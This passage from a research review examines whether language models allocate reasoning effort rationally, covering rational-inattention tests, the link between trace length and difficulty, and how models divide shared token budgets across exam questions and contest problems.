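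The experiments did not vary what an answer was worth or how much computation the model could use. Reviews with different star ratings are also different texts, and some contain less information about the product, however closely the model reads them. An angry one-star review of a good product probably reads much like an angry one-star review of a bad product. These differences in information could produce the pattern in the recovered utilities even if the model did not choose how much attention to give each review.

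Another weakness of the hate speech result is that the language model only answered questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting. A separate program then applied Bayes's rule and chose the classification with the lowest expected loss. An agent built this way should pass NIAS more or less by design. There were also only 200 observations, spread over 36 combinations of true level and chosen level.

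### Hate speech with scrambled words

Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 to label 400 online comments, half of them hateful. They repeated this at eleven noise levels, which set the probability, from 0 to 1, that each word would have characters swapped, replaced, deleted or added. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.5% on clean text to 59.5% when every word was altered, mostly because the share of hateful comments it labelled harmless rose from 11% to 79%.

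Zhao and Abdi tested a version of NIAS that accounts for noise hiding the hateful content. GPT-5.2 passed at every noise level, and the other three models showed no significant violation. Even with every word altered, about nine in ten of the comments GPT-5.2 flagged were hateful, so its flags made sense given the text that was still readable. A keyword filter, which makes no choices about attention, would also pass if it had the same error rates.

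Zhao and Abdi did not test the no improving attention cycles (NIAC) condition. They explain that it imposes no constraint here, because the noise changes only how often a comment appears hateful. They kept the payoffs the same throughout and didn't vary a reasoning budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would read more closely when it was worthwhile.

Zhao and Abdi then estimated an information cost for each model. They assumed that noise makes a hateful comment look harmless with probability α*p*^β, where *p* is the noise level, and that the model classifies the result according to the choice rule. They fitted α, β and a value of *r*/λ for each model, six parameters in all, to 44 accuracy figures. Setting the reward *r* to 1 for every model gives λ. They later repeated the exercise with 1,000 comments. The table compares the two sets of estimates for the same mixture of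 character changes.

| Model | λ from 400 comments | λ from 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.680 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.850 | 0.596 |

Zhao and Abdi interpret a higher λ as a sign that a model pays less attention to the text because reading it is more costly. But with *r* fixed, λ is only another way of expressing accuracy, so a model that reads carefully but lacks the ability to judge the comment gets the same λ as a capable model that skims, if both are equally accurate. λ also depends heavily on the sample, though Zhao and Abdi point out that it changes little when they alter the mixture of noise. On the first set of comments, GPT-3.5 has a lower λ than GPT-5.2, a much newer model. On the larger set, the order reverses and the estimate for GPT-5.2 falls by 45%.

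The fit is also poorer than the paper reports. Its parameters imply that GPT-5.2 correctly labels 83% of clean comments and 72% of those with half their words altered, but its counts give 88.5% and 83.5%.

The way the researchers presented the comments is another problem. They sent several in each request and found that one hateful comment could make a model more likely to flag the others. To limit this, they put only comments with the same correct label in each batch. This grouping tends to help the model, because one obvious case can make it more likely to label the rest correctly. Errors within a batch are also unlikely to be independent, so the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

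### The resemblance to transformer attention

Jain and Krishnamurthy partly justify using the theory by comparing it with attention in transformers. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, make the comparison precise. Let *s*ᵢ be a score for how relevant an earlier token *i* is. The attention weights αᵢ are those that maximise

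Σ αᵢ*s*ᵢ − τ Σ αᵢ log αᵢ

subject to adding up to one. The solution is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/τ), the same exponential form as the choice rule in rational inattention.

The two problems still differ. The second term here is τ times the entropy of the weights, which rewards spreading them out, whereas rational inattention penalizes mutual information. The designers fix τ when they choose the size of the network's vectors, so it doesn't represent the effort of studying a particular task. The formula also gives every token a positive weight, so no token is ever completely neglected. The formula Nguyen and Zhu found in both problems has no bearing on whether an agent opens the style guide.

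### How inferred payoffs can excuse any neglect

If researchers infer an agent's payoffs from its behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the extreme case of a constant utility, which every possible response maximises. Ruling out constant utilities still leaves a set of utilities that fit the data, so Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set instead of a single utility.

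The same difficulty arises with a coding agent that ignores documentation. A low *w*, a low σ² or a high λ would each explain this, and a researcher who chooses these values after seeing the agent's behavior could explain perfect documentation just as well.

Inferring an agent's payoffs from its behavior also makes it impossible to tell rational inattention from skipping work that training didn't reward, because the inferred utility will assign no value to anything the agent learned in training to skip.

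Besides knowing the payoffs, the researcher has to know whether information costs change between problems. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that NIAC holds the exchange rate between payoffs and information costs constant, and that letting it vary gives a weaker condition. The agent that was right 80% of the time at a stake of 1 and 70% at a stake of 3 would pass this weaker test if information cost at least three times as much in the high-stakes problem. To rule out a higher cost as the explanation for the lower accuracy, the researcher has to keep the cost the same across problems or measure it separately.

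### A test that the theory could fail

*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) offers a useful template for testing a language model. It used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the benefit of saving that time for later moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Having less time also made players allocate it less well. The results could have contradicted the theory because Howard measured both benefits instead of assuming that players balanced them.

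In a similar test for a coding agent, the researcher would fix the payoffs in advance and state them in the prompt, for example 3 points for handling edge cases and 1 for documentation. Hidden tests and a fixed marking scheme would determine the score. The agent might care about something other than these points, so the experiment would test the theory together with the assumption that the agent adopts the stated payoffs. A user who tells an agent what is important needs to know whether the two hold together.

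The researcher would next measure each aspect alone by assigning token budgets at random and recording how often the agent succeeds. Suppose this produces the following response curves. An aspect is sometimes acceptable by luck, even with no tokens of its own.

| Tokens spent | Success on edge cases | Success on documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 80% |
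| 6,000 | 80% | 85% |

These curves are enough to calculate the best division of a shared budget, in steps of 2,000 tokens, before the agent attempts the full task.

| Budget | Points for edge cases and documentation | Best division of tokens | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3 and 1 | 4,000 and 0 | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4,000 | 2.5 |
| 6,000 | 3 and 1 | 4,000 and 2,000 | 2.7 |
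| 6,000 | 1 and 3 | 2,000 and 4,000 | 2.8 |

With 4,000 tokens, the agent should neglect whichever aspect is worth fewer points, and if we swap the point values, it should neglect the other aspect instead. With 6,000 tokens, it should do some work on both.

NIAC and NIS can't detect a rigid habit, so it matters to measure the curves. Suppose the agent has 4,000 tokens and always uses them on edge cases. It passes both conditions because its attention is the same in every problem, so using one problem's attention in another changes nothing. The curves show that when documentation is worth 3 points, this agent's expected score is 1.3 points, when it could have been 2.5.

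Curves measured separately may be slightly wrong for the full task, because reading the code once can help with both aspects. To check this, the researcher could run the full task several times, telling the agent to divide its tokens differently each time. The scores would show what the agent could have achieved when it chose the division itself.

The experiment should then vary four factors independently: the points for each aspect, the order in which the instructions list them, the effort needed to investigate one of them, and the total budget. For instance, the researcher could make documentation easier by naming the relevant page of the style guide, after measuring how far this shifts the response curve. Two values for each factor make 16 conditions. If the prompt instead always listed the most valuable aspect first, the researcher couldn't tell whether an agent was prioritizing by value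 or working down the list.

Rational inattention would fail to describe this agent if the tasks it neglected depended on the order of the instructions rather than on the points. It would also fail if the agent kept neglecting documentation after a change in points or cost had made it worth doing, according to the measured curves. A small response in the right direction would be harder to judge, because people also respond less than the standard model predicts. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss of points would count as a failure of the theory.

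To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 290 runs at each value of a factor. Every run counts towards all four factors, so 37 runs in each of the 16 conditions, or 592 in total, would be enough. Detecting interactions, such as a response to points that appears only under a tight budget, would take more. The runs should also cover many different coding tasks, since repeated attempts at one task would show only how the agent handles that task.

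An agent that weighs points against tokens sensibly may still fail because it does not know its own response curves. To test for this, the researcher could include the measured curves in the prompt for half of the runs. If the agent then chose the best division of tokens, its mistake would have been in predicting its own performance. If it kept to the same division even with the curves and the points in the prompt, poor self-knowledge could no longer explain the neglect.

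## Does reasoning length follow difficulty?

When a model answers one question at a time, the length of its reasoning trace is the simplest sign of how it allocates effort. Longer traces on harder problems might mean that the model uses more computation where it helps, but several of the competing explanations predict this pattern. Researchers therefore also need to look at what happens when problems become too hard to solve.

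Suppose a correct answer is worth *v*, each thousand tokens used subtracts γ from the payoff, and a problem needs *d* thousand tokens, after which the model solves it with probability 0.9. The attempt is worthwhile only if 0.9*v* exceeds γ*d*. With *v* = 1 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 18,000 tokens. A resource-rational model that knows *d* uses 17,000 tokens on a problem that needs 17,000 and none on one that needs 19,000. Reasoning length therefore rises with difficulty up to the limit, then drops to zero. Doubling *v* moves the limit to 36,000 tokens. A model that can't judge difficulty in advance has to use some tokens finding out, which would make the drop more gradual.

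The trained-habits view also predicts longer traces on problems that resemble hard ones, but it does not predict that traces will shorten once success becomes unlikely.

Reasoning can also get longer simply because a harder problem requires more steps. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes four single-digit products, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. Any program that follows this method works longer on the larger numbers without weighing whether the extra work is worthwhile.

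### Model traces and human response times

The best-known evidence comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The published study gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' traces. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid becomes another took the most.

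*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response time within a type of problem, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. When trace length and response time were averaged for each of the seven types, the correlation across types was 0.97.

A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. The 0.97 correlation is much higher but comes from only seven points. On the grid puzzles, some of the human time also goes to editing the grid rather than thinking. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* reports a median of 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest.

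People also take longer to read longer problems, so *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) controls for length statistically. Each of its 160 problems gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose such problems because their form doesn't reveal how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model could learn to write more whenever it sees a difficult type.

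Trace length still correlated with the response times of 120 people, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between the two. Some of the correlation may therefore occur without training a model to reason.

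Items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong were also harder for people. People chose the official answer 82.5% of the time on items the model got right, and 47.8% on items it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the items it got wrong may be ambiguous. In that case, the extra time and tokens went to questions that more thought couldn't settle.

Davidson (2025) found a match in more practical work too. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, the reasoning effort of three frontier models predicted how long people took to make the same decisions. Both the models and the people worked harder when important features were held constant, so the cases differed less.

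### The dispute over what the correlation means

In an experiment with gpt-oss-120b, Vankov and colleagues found that removing reasoning tokens rarely hurt performance. They argued that it should have if the tokens measured necessary work. Their comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums used only 12 problems.

Two more critics published letters. Marin Dujmović used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can have similar behaviour profiles without sharing a mechanism. Yueqing Hu suggested that a reasoning trace may influence what the model writes next without recording the computation behind the answer.

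*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* recounts how de Varda and colleagues answered all three. They defended the correlation as an empirical regularity that needs explaining, without claiming that people and models use the same algorithm. The length of a trace can predict human effort even if the trace does not faithfully record the computation. They also maintained that traces are linked to accuracy. They attributed the long traces for trivial sums to a minimum length, above which traces grow with complexity.

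For the question of neglect, whether the extra tokens affect the answer matters more than whether models think like people. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Longer reasoning on harder problems can therefore include many steps that barely affect the answer.

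Some tasks clearly require the extra tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on problems of increasing size. On the harder kinds, with reasoning off or at the minimum, its accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token count grew in proportion to the size of the problem. On some easy kinds, such as finding the largest number in a list, it needed no reasoning and its token count did not grow with the list, so a longer prompt alone is not enough to produce a longer trace.

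In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) narrowed down which kind of difficulty matters by finding the trace length at which the model was most likely to solve each problem correctly. This length was greater for problems that made the model keep track of more successive steps, but it did not depend on how many states the system in the problem could be in. One would expect this from a model working through a procedure, as in the multiplication example.

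### What changes with the effort setting

If a model weighed the benefit of each token against a penalty for using it, a higher effort setting might change which problems get the longest traces. Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang tested this in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* by running gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six tasks adapted from de Varda and colleagues. They left out the grid puzzles.

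They also compared pairs of arithmetic problems in which one was harder because it used subtraction instead of addition, required carrying, or had a third number or a second digit. The table shows how well the models matched people at each setting.

| Effort setting | Correlation with human times across tasks | Arithmetic comparisons where the harder kind got more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.893 | 16 of 16 |
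| Medium | 0.887 | 16 of 16 |
| High | 0.892 | 15 of 16 |

The match was sometimes detailed. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts showed the same difference. Hu and Wang use details like this to argue against a simple template. They think training has already fixed how the model allocates its reasoning, and that the effort setting only puts an upper limit on it.

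They also cite earlier work by Hu and others on small models that learned by imitating the traces of reasoning models. The small models still wrote long traces, but their length had an average correlation of only 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. This counts against the simplest form of Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because copying long demonstrations reproduced only part of the pattern, and reinforcement learning seems to have contributed the rest.

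The effort experiment is weaker evidence, because the setting changed trace lengths only modestly, even outside arithmetic. Hu and Wang acknowledge that stable correlations are uninformative where the manipulation fails. Even a strong manipulation might not have changed the correlations, because they were calculated on the logarithms of tokens and times. If high effort had doubled the length of every trace, the correlations would have stayed the same. They therefore can't distinguish an upper limit from the multiplier that Sun and colleagues describe. The nearly constant trace lengths do favour a limit, but only for these two models.

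The statistical test was inconclusive too. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change between settings with how well they fit no change. Researchers usually take a value below one third as moderate evidence of no change. Hu and Wang's 12 pairs of correlations gave values between 0.41 and 0.43.

A policy fixed in training could still be resource-rational, since the model could have learned the best trace length for each level of difficulty under the token penalty used in training. But it wouldn't adjust when a user changed the penalty or the stakes.

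### Puzzles on which reasoning shrinks

A drop in effort on very hard problems would be more informative, and Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported one in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

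As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer traces and their accuracy declined. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, the traces began to shrink, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This rise and fall in trace length looks like what a resource-rational model would produce.

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models could solve the puzzles but declined to write out long lists of moves. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped, giving brevity as the reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model can write from memory even if it can't carry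 out thousands of moves correctly.

Token limits can't explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the final list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve, both within the limit of 64,000. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that their estimates of the available tokens were wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models the solution method, which did not help. This counts against the idea that the models gave up because finding a method was too much work. The result is equally consistent with models making mistakes in long sequences and with models avoiding writing them out.

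Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated these two possibilities by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, which points to inability. Total tokens fell from that size onwards, partly because each run ended at the first mistake. But tokens per request also fell, which shorter runs alone don't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the decline as the model's implicit recognition that it couldn't solve the puzzle.

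Another of their experiments casts doubt on that interpretation. When two copies of the model took turns at the same puzzle, they began to fail at only four disks but kept using many tokens, often moving back and forth without making progress. If the model had reached a stable judgement that the puzzle was not worth attempting, the pair should have stopped too, unless each copy treated the other's moves as a sign of progress.

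In the River Crossing puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which Lawsen pointed out has no solution. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs if the boat held four, but it used the most tokens, and did worst, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs was thus a poor measure of difficulty, and the model's token use followed the real difficulty more closely.

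### Newer models and the question of giving up

The decline also appears in newer models, on tasks other than listing moves. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) graded mathematics problems from level 0 (used for calibration) to level 3. Correct solutions were rare above level 0. The table gives the average output in thousands of tokens.

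| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

GPT 5.4 Pro comes closest to the predicted rise and fall. Its output grows by almost half from level 0 to level 1, then shrinks by almost half by level 3. Output from most of the other models declines more gently. In failed runs alone, Claude Opus 4.6 used 101.7 thousand tokens at level 0 and 73.9 thousand at level 3. That is 27% less, but still a lot of reasoning on problems the model hardly ever solves. If tokens had a substantial price and the model could judge its own chances well, it would have stopped far earlier.

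When a model explicitly gives up on a problem, it tends to do so late. *TopoBench* (2026) examined 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at hard topological puzzles. The attempts in which the model explicitly gave up used 23% more tokens on average than other failures, and none used fewer than 22,305. Most ended near the token limit, so the model seems to have given up because it was running out of tokens. Harder puzzles produced both longer traces and more attempts that ended in giving up, so it is difficult to say how far one led to the other.

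*OckBench* (2025) also found no consistent drop in token use on the hardest problems. Across nine configurations of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as the chance of success fell. On problems the models rarely solved, token use varied widely and was often high.

People and models also differ across attempts at the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found that on the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than successful ones. Even so, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from models. The data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the result for models compares different models and doesn't show when any single model will stop.

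The pattern also depends on the task. When a study of relational reasoning problems analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, though each model had made only five to eight errors. *How AI agents search* found that search agents' correct answers to questions mostly came with shorter traces and fewer repeated queries, though the differences were small and some agents did not show them.

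The traces contain some signs that an attempt is going badly. Failed traces on the grid puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length. On the relational problems, failed traces were more repetitive. A model could save tokens by using these signs to decide when to stop. But the signs are only statistical tendencies, so the model would sometimes end an attempt that was about to succeed.

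### Overthinking easy problems and dropping good ideas

Researchers call unnecessary reasoning on simple problems "overthinking." On the easier puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often reached a correct solution early in its reasoning trace and then explored wrong ones. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, the solutions it considered tended to become less accurate as the trace continued. Non-reasoning versions of the models did as well or better on easy puzzles with fewer tokens.

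Smaller models can be especially wasteful. Within the Qwen3.5 family, *OckBench* found that moving to a larger model improved accuracy and cut output length by a factor of 4.4. Users pay for all this text, and in the median run that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the output cost. The paper also found that higher effort settings often improved accuracy only slightly.

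Wang and colleagues attribute overthinking to rewards that depend only on the final answer, which they say discourage risk and lead models to keep verifying simple results. This can be sensible when tokens are free. Suppose an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and a 500-token check would catch the error. At the price in the opening example, the check costs 0.025 and gains 0.001, so it would be worth running if tokens were free but isn't at that price. Overthinking may therefore show that the model learned to act as if tokens cost less than the user pays for them.

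A model should stop reasoning early when a question is missing a necessary premise. If a user asks how long a train journey takes at 80 kilometres an hour but never gives the distance, more computation can't produce the answer, so the model should notice the gap and ask for the distance. The impossible River Crossing puzzles posed a similar challenge. Lawsen argues that the scoring penalised models for recognising that no solution existed, but doesn't count how often they did. Such recognition also can't explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

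The opposite error, underthinking, includes abandoning a promising approach too early. Wang and colleagues attribute it to training that gives models too little incentive to explore. In the mathematics study above, models switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, even as their total output fell. The simplest interpretation is that models give up on each approach sooner when a problem is hard.

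Frequent switching can be the right choice. If an approach has a 2% chance of working with another 10,000 tokens and a fresh one has a 5% chance, the model should switch. Counting switches alone therefore doesn't reveal whether models drop good ideas. To test that, a researcher could cut a trace where the model changed strategy, make the model continue with the old approach many times, and compare the success rate with that of traces that switched.

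### The missing variable

In the comparisons of trace length with difficulty, every correct answer was worth the same. They show that models adapt the length of their reasoning to the problem. But a model could do this without considering what an answer is worth, either by following procedures that take more steps on harder problems or by having learned which problems usually need long solutions.

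In the coding example, an agent might reason at length about strings containing emoji because they are difficult, and briefly about documentation because it is easy. Its trace lengths would follow difficulty even if the maintainer cared only about the documentation.

A direct test would be to give a model the same problems with different stated rewards, at a fixed price per token. In the opening example, doubling the reward raises the point of abandonment from 18,000 to 36,000 tokens. If trace length peaked at the same difficulty whatever the reward, the decline beyond that peak would not come from weighing value against cost, even if the traces closely matched human response times.

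## Does effort follow value when questions share a budget?

Studies of trace length don't state a reward for each question, but an exam can do so by assigning points. If the questions share one token budget, a model that balances points against tokens should use more tokens on questions worth more points, at least when the questions are equally hard. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* tested this on seven reasoning models: two small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

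The researchers built exams of 5, 10 and 20 problems from a collection of competition mathematics, with 50 exams of each length. In the prompt, they listed every question with its points, gave the token budget and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. It wrote one reasoning trace for the whole exam, then gave its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget. Every question was worth 10 points in some exams, while in others the researchers drew each question's points at random from 1 to 15, so points were unrelated to difficulty or position.

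### What determines how many tokens a question gets

To measure effort, the researchers split each trace at the labels "Q1", "Q2" and so on, and counted the tokens after each label. They treated a question as worked on if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages. To get the solving order, they ranked these questions by the average position of their tokens in the trace.

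The table shows rank correlations averaged over the seven models, where −1 means two rankings are exactly opposite. The figures for position and difficulty come from exams whose questions were all worth equal points, and each figure controls for the other factor.

| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
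| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Solving order and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

A question's point value made almost no difference to how much effort models spent on it or when they tackled it. Models mostly worked through the questions in the order listed, and the later a question came, the fewer tokens it got. This pattern was stronger in longer exams.

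Even a perfect allocator would fall short of a correlation of 1 between effort and points. Suppose 20 questions have different point values, each takes the same number of tokens, and the budget covers five. The best plan is to answer the five most valuable questions, which gives a correlation of 0.75. Real questions need different numbers of tokens, so the maximum is probably lower, but 0.11 is still very weak. A model that answered only the first five questions would show a correlation of −0.75 between effort and position, and the measured −0.48 is more than halfway to that figure.

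In 20-question exams, the correlation between effort and points was about 0.2 for the three Qwen3 models and roughly zero for both versions of DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was one of the most sequential models and worked on the fewest questions. It averaged 4.5 in a 10-question exam and 4.7 in a 20-question exam, so it neglected almost 10 more questions when the exam doubled in length.

The pattern was even stronger when four of the models had to predict what short Python functions would return. The budget was about three times what a typical question needed. The models solved the questions in almost exactly the order listed (0.99), and the correlation between effort and points was 0.02.

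### Did the tokens go to the best questions?

Working in order would do little harm if the early questions happened to offer many points per token. To check, the researchers had each model attempt each question on its own with up to 40,960 tokens. A question's score was its points divided by the tokens used, or zero if the attempt failed.

They then compared the questions a model had worked on in the exam with an equal number of the questions that yielded the most per token. In 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the average overlap was 0.59, exactly what picking questions at random would give. The overlap with the earliest questions in the list was 0.76.

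With equal points and a random order, the overlap between the questions the model worked on and the best questions was slightly below chance, at 0.47 against 0.53. The definition of "worked on" may partly explain this, because it leaves out an easy question solved in 150 tokens unless the model returns to it, even though solving it that quickly is an excellent use of the budget.

In the easiest-first exams, 32% of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when given each one alone with the large budget. This share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model. Not all of these tokens were foreseeably wasted, since a model can't always tell in advance that it will fail, and it might have solved some of these questions on a second attempt.

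### Planning prompts and an equal split

Telling the model to plan is one simple remedy. The researchers added a sentence saying that questions differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they need, and that the model should plan how to use its budget to maximise its score. In 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%. A hint that skipping questions was allowed raised it by only 5 percentage points, and a hint to recheck answers didn't help.

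Planning didn't make the models choose better questions. They followed the listed order about as closely as before, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five, it fell from 0.20 to 0.03. When told to plan, the models apparently spread their reasoning across the questions. This can lower the score when a question needs a minimum amount of reasoning to earn any points.

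The researchers also compared the models' own allocation with an equal split, in which the model answered each question in a separate prompt with the same share of the budget. Harder questions were worth more in this comparison. With five questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the two methods were about even, and with 20, all seven models did worse than with the equal split, by an average of 5 points. Separate prompts also keep questions from interfering with each other, so allocation may not explain the whole difference. But an equal split is a weak baseline because it uses no information about the questions.

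### Comparing models with their own best allocation

*R³-Bench* tests whether models direct a shared budget to the problems they can solve with the least effort. Every problem is worth one point, so the benchmark can't show whether effort follows value. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. There are 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The researchers set each model's budget at 20% or 80% of what it had used on such contests without a limit. They measured the budget in output tokens when the model had no tools and in tool actions when it did.

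They also measured response curves by giving each model every problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. For every contest, they then checked all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of these levels or nothing. They call the best assignment that fits the budget the "oracle".

Across six models, three subjects, two budgets and two settings, the models scored below the oracle in 71 of 72 comparisons and matched it in the other. Without tools, the average shortfall was 1.16 problems out of six. The table shows the programming results for three models, with each model's score first and the oracle's second.

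| Model | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.38 / 3.12 | 3.06 / 4.62 | 2.60 / 4.90 | 4.10 / 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.42 / 2.94 | 3.44 / 5.24 | 2.78 / 2.96 | 4.72 / 5.46 |
| Hy-3 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 2.96 / 3.88 | 1.00 / 3.00 | 1.38 / 3.56 |

Prompt length doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, their success rate was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

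The count of 71 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the oracle benefits from luck. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% at each of two budget levels. With five runs per level, the better of the two measured rates will average 62%, and the oracle's score uses that higher figure. A model that allocated its budget perfectly would therefore still tend to fall short. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and some in the table are probably too large for luck alone to explain.

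*R³-Bench* also compares the models with an equal split of the budget. At the larger budget and without tools, the equal split beat three of the six models according to the abstract, but four according to the results section (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). The comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's 25 separate runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the contest budget, whereas the model's own score is an average over five attempts at the contest.

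The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are weak evidence of how those models ration reasoning, because the researchers ran both with reasoning turned off. Their normal output was so short that a budget of 20% of it was sometimes tiny. GPT-5.5, for example, had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems. Claude Opus 4.8 had the only tie with the oracle, on mathematics with tools, where its budget was a single action. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may ration a budget better.

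### Why models missed problems they could solve

Ten people read the records of 18,000 runs and labelled the main reason for each miss on a problem that the oracle would have allocated budget to. Only one person labelled each run, so agreement between readers can't be measured.

With the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed problems because they had spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for between 42% (GLM-5.2) and 95% (Hy-3) of their misses. With the 80% budget, four models most often missed problems because they made partial progress on a problem they could solve alone, then gave up before submitting an answer. Qwen3.7-Max mostly started problems too late under both budgets.

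In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, running without a reasoning mode, had ten tool actions and spent all of them on the third problem, a nominally easy one. It rewrote the program, fixed compilation errors, and got a version that ran but was wrong. It never opened the other five problems. It had solved four of those five when given each one separately with a budget of two actions, so ten actions would have been enough for all four. These four meet this report's definition of neglect, and the model probably never compared them with the problem it was working on.

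Tools narrowed the gap to the oracle in 27 of 36 matched comparisons. They let an agent see how its work is going, but the way *R³-Bench* counts the budget may matter as much. With tools, only computing actions count against the budget, so an agent can solve a problem by reasoning alone without using any of it. Feedback also didn't always lead agents to change strategy. Four models substantially changed strategy in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs with tools, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did.

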